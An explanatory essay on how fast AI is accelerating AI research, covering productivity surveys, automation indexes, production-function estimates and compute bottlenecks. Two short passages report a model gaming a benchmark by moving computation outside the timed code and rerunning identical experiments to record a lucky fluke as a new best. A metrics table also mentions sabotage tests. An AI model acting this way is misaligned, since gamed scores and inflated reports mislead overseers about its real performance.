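Productivity uplift is harder to measure, so companies ask their staff to estimate it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of project they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because of a result from METR.

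In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing for each coding task whether the developer could use AI. According to Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. He attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI. The developers were also using models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown result is out of date. Their error in judging their own speed is more relevant today. They overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5, and the same error would turn a true uplift of 2.7 into a reported 4, though nobody knows whether the error would stay in proportion at that level.

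As AI tools have become more useful, developers have come to prefer working with them so strongly that METR can no longer easily repeat its experiment, which would take the tools away at random. It instead surveyed a broad group of engineers and researchers, who reported an average uplift of about 2. METR's earlier trial had shown that such self-reports are unreliable.

### Work led by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which records how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August,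 up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product rated its own contribution.

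Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The result shows that Claude is doing a new kind of work, but not how much time this saves. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research and development overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be well below that, because Claude's share does take time, or well above it, because AI also helps with most of the rest. The rise is also steep partly because of the scale. When most tasks are at AL3, a modest improvement can move many of them to AL4 at once. Claude "leading" a quarter of research is therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding in April that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

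OpenAI announced a similar milestone that month, a system it calls an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's supporting data for the first seven months of 2026, agents' success rates rose for most task lengths. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

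### Speed on a fixed task

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 17 times, Opus 4.6 reached 34, and Mythos Preview reached 52 in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

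The models clearly improved by this measure, but Anthropic cautions that the numbers are weak evidence about real training. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and code that engineers have already optimised has less waste to remove. The task also has a fixed goal and a score that a machine can check, and AI is best suited to work of this kind. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic discarded those scores. Recent models pass nearly all the human-based thresholds in this suite of research tasks, and Anthropic no longer uses the suite to show that a model falls short of automating research.

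Research taste is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed each model the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. At 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is evidence that taste is improving from one model to the next, but the 51% and 64% figures come from moments selected because the researcher had chosen poorly.

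### The bend in the index before Claude Mythos Preview

A capability index measures progress most directly because it measures what the research produces. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest sign of an acceleration. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score per model.

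Anthropic built its own version for the Mythos Preview system card, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic then plotted the scores of its best models over time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier to get a slope ratio. If scores first rose by 10 points a year and later by 20, the slope ratio would be 2.

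Anthropic tried placing the bend at the date of each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The range is wide because the lines are fitted to only a few data points and few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. A ratio of 2 would mean progress was twice as fast only if each point on the index took the same amount of research to gain, and the method doesn't guarantee that.

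Even a reliable bend in the trend does not show what caused it, so when the slope rises, someone has to find out why. Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration, because if progress has not sped up at all, AI has not doubled the pace of progress. Epoch's index gives a good reason for caution about causes, since Epoch dates the start of its faster trend to early 2024, about a year before Claude Code existed.

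Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the bend. The most direct evidence came from interviews. The people behind the gains Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, although it gave some external reviewers more information.

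It also argued that any acceleration in the index would be due to the earlier models that had helped to build Mythos Preview, and that Mythos Preview's own effect on research had yet to appear. That is a good reason not to use the graph to estimate Mythos Preview's contribution. But it gives little reassurance, because if weaker models had caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one.

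Anthropic's technical staff put their uplift from Mythos Preview at about 4 on average. But Anthropic estimated that this gave a progress multiplier below 2, because research also needs computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It estimated that a multiplier of 2 would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

Finally, staff credited the model with several major research contributions in the first weeks of use. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic investigated only claims that the model had contributed, so it could not have found contributions that everyone had overlooked.

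Anthropic based its overall verdict less on these arguments than on everyday experience with Mythos Preview. From that experience, the responsible executive judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. In one of the failures described in the system card, counting experiments would have overstated the model's productivity. After an optimisation task, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such fluke as a new best.

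### What a true fourfold uplift would imply

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, responded in detail to Anthropic's figure of 4 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. He objected that "productivity uplift" has several meanings with very different implications.

He finds serial labour acceleration the most useful meaning. An acceleration of 4 means that AI helps the company as much as having everyone work four times as fast without it, at everything including meetings and thinking. Making the company four times as large would help much less, because adding people who work in parallel is less useful than speeding up the existing staff. Another possible meaning is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That number can be very large if people spent the week on tasks they took on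 only because they took little effort with AI, like the 800 fixes.

To convert serial labour acceleration into progress, Greenblatt uses a production function like the gentler bakery rule:

$$P = L^{0.55} C^{0.45}$$

Here $L$ is the factor by which everyone works faster, $C$ is the factor by which experiment compute grows, and $P$ is the resulting speed-up in software progress. If computing power stays the same, an $L$ of 4 makes software improve about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to growing training runs, which agents do not speed up, so AI progress as a whole becomes

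$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.77$$

times as fast. This is close to Anthropic's threshold. Greenblatt did not believe that the acceleration was really 4, and guessed about 1.55, with low confidence. If he came to believe in a true 4, his median estimate of the time until an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3.

He was also sceptical of Anthropic's claim that doubling progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times the one reported. Under his formula, 5.3 would be enough, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require around 8. For an uplift of 40 to only double progress, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, just below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that he finds plausible. Either Anthropic thinks research depends more on computing power than he does, or its survey respondents were giving a general impression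 that fits no particular definition. He asked Anthropic to publish the survey's questions and to say what its leaders believed the true acceleration was. *When AI builds itself* later described the question in more detail, including that it excludes work people took up only because of AI, but Anthropic still did not give its own estimate of serial labour acceleration.

### An estimate from code output

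In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate the research speedup without surveys, using the eightfold rise in code. He asked how much more research a person completes if they produce eight times as much code and AI helps with nothing else.

The simplest version of his calculation also follows the gentler bakery rule. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the exponent on code is 0.5, and an eightfold increase gives an uplift of

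$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and everything else a researcher does. Kwa then changed the elasticity, assuming that researchers always divide their time to get the most research done.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
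| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimated uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they have moved their time towards coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same output. The size of the speed-up and the ease of substitution have almost offsetting effects on the uplift. They offset most closely when code output has risen by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold increase here.

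The calculation also rules out the harsher bakery rule, under which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Under that rule, researchers who once spent half their time coding could at most double their research, so they would not have produced eight times as much code unless most of it was of little use.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. When Kwa allowed AI to speed up routine code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. Unnecessarily long code could lower the uplift more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this range comes from only ten people. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2. Researchers might also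 write code of little value because writing it has become fun. For example, Kwa's METR colleagues made an interactive diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have built by hand.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any speedup from AI outside coding. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the simple calculation would give 3.2 instead of 2.83. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and Claude, rather than another person, checked his mathematics.

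Greenblatt's formula puts these estimates on one scale:

| Serial labour acceleration | Where the number comes from | Speed of software progress | Speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 3.5 | Needed to double software progress | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey, taken literally | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | Needed to double all AI progress | 2.5 | 2.0 |

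The two independent estimates imply that AI makes software progress about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. Both are consistent with Anthropic's view that AI had not doubled the pace, though Kwa's estimate is much closer to a doubling than Anthropic's remark about a tenfold gap suggests. Todd similarly judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

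The table also shows that the threshold is ambiguous. Anthropic describes it once as a doubling of "AI progress" and once as two years of "AI R&D progress" in one. If the survey's answer of 4 were exactly right, software would already be improving more than twice as fast, but AI progress as a whole would not. The choice of description therefore could determine whether the threshold has been met at an acceleration of 4, though it makes little difference at 2.5.

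Kwa had a different worry. The threshold leaves out growth in computing power, so total progress could speed up a great deal before Anthropic reached it. He calculated that if computing power grew eightfold while labour acceleration rose to 3.5, AI research would be moving about five times as fast by the time the threshold applied.

### Metrics for tracking automation

Much of this disagreement comes from missing data that the companies could collect. In March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues) proposed 14 metrics, some for research speed and some for whether people can still oversee the research.

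| Source of the data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons between AI, people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; the role of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers divide their time; how many AI outputs have defects; incidents in which AI subverts research |
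| Company records | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company divides its computing power; computing power's share of research spending; which actions AI may take without approval |

No single metric is probably reliable on its own, so it is better to read several together. For example, a rise in computing power's share of research spending could be a sign of automation, but it could also just mean that chips had become more expensive. If the number of researchers fell at the same time, automation would be the more likely explanation.

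The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance is the metric closest to the AI R&D progress multiplier, because it measures algorithmic progress directly. To turn it into a multiplier, someone would still have to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved without AI.

Records of how researchers spend their time would improve the estimates based on code. Kwa had to assume that Anthropic's researchers once spent half their time coding, and guess the share today. With both figures, he could estimate how easily coding replaces other research work. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting this data with automatic time-tracking software, which would raise concerns about staff privacy. They also recommend that governments set up confidential channels for more sensitive figures, such as how each company divides its computing power, and perhaps publish only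 industry-wide totals.

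## How far research speed depends on compute and experiments

A company doing AI research has to divide its chips between the AI systems that write code and propose ideas, and the experiments that test those ideas. It can get more thinking done by using a better model or running more copies of its current one, but the experiments still need chips. The speed of research therefore depends on how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

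### A formula with two inputs

The two bakery rules set the elasticity of substitution at 1 and at 0. Economists have a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which allows any value. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for AI research:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

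Here $F$ is research effort, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is thinking labour by people or AI. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$, which is the gentler bakery rule.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that labour has a weight of 0.6 and compute a weight of 0.4. Both inputs start at 1, so $F$ also starts at 1. If progress is proportional to research effort, later values of $F$ are speed-ups. (Whitfill and Wu also allow for researchers who duplicate each other's work, which would make the speed-ups smaller.)

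| Elasticity of substitution | 1,000 times the labour, same compute | 1,000 times the labour, a tenth of the compute | 1,000,000 times the labour, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 63 | 25 | 3,981 |
| 2 | 375 | 365 | about 360,000 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can make research more than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments limit its speed. With a thousand times the labour but a tenth of the compute, research would go at a quarter of its original speed. At an elasticity of 2, the same cut in compute would make almost no difference.

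The middle row matters most for interpreting a multiplier. When compute falls tenfold, the speed-up falls from 63 to about 25, although the company still runs the same number of copies of the same AI at the same speed.

That calculation cuts only the chips used for experiments, but the copies need chips too. Whitfill and Wu calculate the number of copies by dividing the computing power available to run them, adjusted for better algorithms, by the amount each copy needs. If the company lost nine-tenths of all its chips, it would have 100 times the original labour instead of 1,000, and the speed-up would fall from 63 to 6.3. If we ignore the small human staff, the speed-up falls tenfold at every elasticity, because in the formula, cutting both inputs to a tenth also cuts output to a tenth.

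### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that when researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company will buy many more chips per employee if it can easily replace researchers with chips, and hardly any more if it can't. Assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix, $\sigma$ is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

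Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff, and wages came from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. Nobody had published how much compute the companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

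Their first version of the formula uses raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking can easily replace compute. The second version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more chips, so the same computing power is enough for fewer of them. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for the harsher bakery rule.

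The two versions give different results because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if the two were good substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not replace it with more researchers.

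Neither version is convincing. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes it completely. The second version has a different problem. Research compute in the data is assumed to be a third of training compute for every company and year, so the number of frontier experiments never varies. The second estimate therefore depends on changes in headcount rather than on any observed change in experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

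They report that the opposite results hold in several checks. With DeepMind's data alone, for example, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But calculating the price of compute another way lowers the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89. In the illustrative example, 1,000 times the labour would give a speed-up of about 440 times with an estimate of 2.58, and about 31 times with 0.89.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings "inconclusive" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They cite the quality of the data and the fact that nobody knows whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs get larger, which is where the two versions differ. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, almost the reverse of the ratio that Whitfill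 and Wu assumed. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity would not change, but it could be badly distorted if that factor changed over time.

Giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that experiments are the best next step. Because such a trial would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human teams. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

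### Borrowing estimates from the rest of the economy

Without good data on AI research, some economists use figures from other industries. One estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with equal weights on labour and compute, a similar value for AI research would cap the speed-up at about 6, regardless of the number or ability of researchers. Published estimates of the elasticity imply caps from about 2 to about 100.

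Forethought, a research organisation, considers most of these caps too low. The estimates behind them come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and applying them to AI means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of better or faster ones. Researchers can run smaller experiments or stop bad ones early, options that have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because people reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast AI workers might reorganise research in this way within weeks.

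These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish what the right figure is. Forethought chooses an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, partly because it finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. Because this range is partly based on an expected speed-up, it isn't independent evidence for a high multiplier. Forethought also says that the choice within its range matters little until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. But by its own formula, a thousandfold increase gives a speed-up of about 10 at the low end of the range and 32 at the high end.

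### Amdahl's law and better-chosen experiments

Computer engineers know this kind of limit as Amdahl's law. If a program spends 40% of its time on steps that can't go faster, speeding up the other 60% can make the program at most 2.5 times as fast. The first row of the table above is the same calculation, because an elasticity of 0.5 amounts to adding up the time each kind of work takes.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the argument to the multipliers of Kokotajlo and Lifland. AI research includes many activities, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. Suppose there are 200 of them, and AI barely helps with ten that together make up 1% of the work. Research can then go at most 100 times as fast. For a multiplier of 2,000, no more than 0.05% of the work could continue at its old speed.

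The discussion that followed resolved part of this objection. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher thirty times as fast, so even the ten stubborn activities would speed up thirtyfold and the cap would rise from 100 to 3,000. A commenter also observed that the same argument would apply to pure mathematics, even though a billion fast copies of the best mathematicians would surely make progress more than a thousand times as fast. The essay's author agreed that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A system with no weak spots may take longer to build, which would delay the milestone but not change its multiplier.

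Experiments are a different matter, because a chip doesn't run faster when the researcher waiting for it thinks faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a better researcher would choose better experiments. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of the researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 2, but if the chosen experiments were worth five times as much, progress would be about five times as fast. Their claim amounts to adding a term to the formula:

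$$M = q \times F(K, L)$$

Here $M$ is the AI R&D progress multiplier, and $q$ is the value of an average experiment compared with those people would have chosen. Research taste multiplies everything else in this formula.

The reply is right that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, and that researchers don't have to run the experiments they would have run without AI. But the essay argues that progress isn't simply a set of factors multiplied together, since choosing better experiments doesn't clean data or evaluate a model's legal advice. It also predicts that AI will learn to choose experiments well only long after it can carry them out.

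The reply also changes what the multiplier measures. If AI ability increased only $L$, its effect would shrink as experiments became the limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that already had 1,000 times the original labour would gain almost nothing from an AI that was twice as productive. If the AI instead chose experiments that were twice as valuable, progress would be twice as fast at any elasticity. Research taste is therefore how intelligence can raise the multiplier without more compute.

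How much taste a given multiplier requires depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured. If labour grows a thousandfold, as in the illustrative table, and the elasticity is 0.5, $F$ is 2.5. To reach Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 25, the AI's experiments must then be worth ten times as much as people's. The forecasters' survey puts the gap between the median researcher and the best at a factor of 3.25, so a tenfold improvement is about two such gaps. At an elasticity of 1, $F$ is 63, and the company would reach 25 even if the AI's experiments were worth less than half as much as people's. A multiplier of 25 could therefore come from AI with much better taste than people or from a huge number of AIs with worse taste.

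### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Choosing experiments well saves compute only if small experiments can show what will work in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated this for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

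They took a small model, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a total gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times. This is direct evidence that multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland also multiplied separate gains to get their first estimate for a superhuman AI researcher, 417, which they set aside as too high.

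The large gains came from two changes whose value grows with computing power. One was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an earlier design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. The other change was the "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion as their computing power grows. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

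The largest model in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of 2023 models. Even then, they could account for a gain of only 3,360 times, well short of 22,000. The finding that small models benefit much less is better supported than the exact percentages.

If the best ideas show their full value only in large models, researchers with few chips may overlook them. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. This favours Whitfill and Wu's second version of the formula, with its near-frontier experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage in very small models by comparing how performance improved with size. A researcher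 with good taste could perhaps have done the same in 2017, although Gundlach and colleagues already knew which invention to test.

The result also weakens an argument that compute is only a mild constraint. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays the same because the frontier moves too. Forethought responds that the number of these experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithms kept improving. But if much of the measured improvement came from using existing inventions at a larger scale, steady progress doesn't prove that researchers had enough experiments.

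A multiplier calculated from real data can be too high if the no-AI baseline comes from smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results of Gundlach and colleagues as efficiency gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. In logarithmic terms, the frontier rate is 2.3 times the small-scale rate. Someone who compared a company's progress at the frontier with a no-AI baseline based on small models would therefore find a multiplier of 2.3 even if AI had contributed nothing. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition avoids this problem by holding compute nearly fixed in both cases, which no growing company does.

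### Picking the low apples

So far the formulas have treated all improvements as alike, so that enough AI labour can find anything a person could. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, where a person can reach every apple but a robot can reach only the lower ones. The share of apples still on the tree is

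$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda) e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples that AI agents can reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and on AI agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

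Suppose the robot can reach half the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar, with $r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$.

| Amount spent | Apples left by agents alone | Apples left by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 61% |
| 20 | 50% | 14% |

In this example, agents alone are far ahead at first but then stall, and people alone overtake them after about 7 units of spending. A sensible company would use both, starting with agents. Money spent on agents initially gives five times the return of money spent on people, but that return falls as the easy improvements run out. After 2.2 units the two returns are equal, and the company would switch to people. From then on, people make the same proportional progress as they would have made without agents, but from a better starting position.

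With the same AI throughout, the multiplier would be 5 if measured at the very start of this process and 1 if measured after the switch. Under the production functions above, a better AI speeds up research for as long as the company uses it, whereas in Cunningham and Shetty's model it gives a single jump, followed by another when an AI with a longer reach arrives.

The evidence they collected up to March 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to his code for training a small language model. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes, but said they were not "novel, ground-breaking" research. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, participants reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Two of the contributions from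 AI systems saved about 1% each, by using faster library calls and combining operations. Muon, a new training method invented by people, had saved 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent of that period could add the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem. A second run of the same agent would add less, because the first would already have found most of the improvements that agent could find. Newer models can presumably find more. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to look smooth from outside, because companies release models so often and human discoveries expose new improvements for agents to find.

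Their model leaves out the cost of experiments and the way agents help people work faster. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming any limit on what AI can find. If AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training, the other part soon uses most of the computing power, and further gains in the first hardly matter. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

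### Long training runs and scarce data

New algorithms become a new model only after a training run, and large runs take a long time. A company that spends eight months of each year on research and four on training produces one generation of models a year. If AI reduced the research time to nothing, the company would produce three. More efficient algorithms could shorten the run, but the company might prefer to train a larger model instead. Cunningham and Shetty expect pre-training to be among the hardest parts of AI development for agents to improve, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

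Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that training a superhuman coder in the research skills it lacked would take substantially more computing power than training its coding skills did. For example, agents might have to practise by working in teams on long research projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people without AI help would need about five years to develop the better algorithms required to make such training feasible.

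Research taste may also be hard to teach because data is scarce. Developers can check a program by running tests, but nobody can quickly check whether a research idea was good. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest asking a model to predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or to pick out the most promising breakthroughs from the six months after its training data ends. They admit that correct answers are hard to obtain for many such tasks and that this could be a serious obstacle. If so, data would be scarcest for the one skill that could compensate for the shortage of compute.

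Opinions differ on whether data will be a bottleneck. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* predicts that fields such as law and business planning will need their own data and experts. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to replace much of what people now provide. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck but also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the data they have.

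### How much of a multiplier to credit to the AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland's factors can be used to estimate roughly how much of the research speedup comes from the quality of the AI's thinking, as opposed to its speed and numbers. Because the factors are multiplied together, each one's share can be calculated from its logarithm. For the superhuman AI researcher, speed and numbers contributed a factor of 21, while better researchers contributed 2.5, or 1.25 after the penalty for making them all alike. Quality accounts for about 7% of the multiplier of 25, or 28% without the penalty. The next milestone multiplies progress by a further 10 through taste alone, which raises quality's share to a little under half of the combined multiplier of 250. These percentages are only as reliable as the factors, which involve guesswork.

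They also depend on what counts as the AI's ability. Thirty times as many copies of a system that couldn't do research would contribute nothing, so speed and numbers have value only because the system is competent. A competent system with a tenth of the chips would lose nine-tenths of its effect. Losing either the competence or most of the chips would therefore remove most of the multiplier, and the two losses add up to more than the whole. Cunningham and Shetty find the same problem with their apples, because people and agents could both have picked the low apples.

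Each input's contribution to research is easier to work out for small changes. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money as effectively as possible, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If the same share held for research, 1% more labour would give about 0.33% more research effort. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, a thousandfold increase in labour would then speed up research by a factor of 10, compared with 63 in the illustrative example.

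One method treats a better model as equivalent to running more copies of a worse one. Existing estimates imply that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies, so ten points would be equivalent to running 4.5 to 20 times as many. The effect on research would be much smaller. If running AI took a fifth of a company's research spending (a hypothetical figure, since no company publishes the real one), ten extra points would multiply research effort by 1.35 to 1.8. The estimates are old and combine two studies that used different tasks. The method also counts ability only as a substitute for more copies, so it would miss the benefit of an AI that chose experiments no number of weaker copies would have thought of.

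Nobody can yet say how much of a company's measured multiplier comes from its AI's ability. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would vary labour and experiment compute. To isolate ability, it would need another group of teams with the same staff, chips and number of agents, but a different model. The ratio between the groups' rates of progress would measure how much the better model added.

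## Whether these measures can rise without limit

Multipliers and growth rates look unbounded, which can mean three things. It can mean that the scale has no maximum. It can mean that the quantity itself can keep rising, which doesn't follow from the first, because a child stops growing however long the tape measure is. Or it can mean that the quantity would pass every finite number before some definite date.

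### Infinite multipliers

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, the AI R&D progress multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, so people without AI would need about 19,000 years to match one week of progress. They also note that the multiplier could become infinite. AI might eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could have made, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could, and no amount of time would then be enough for people to catch up.

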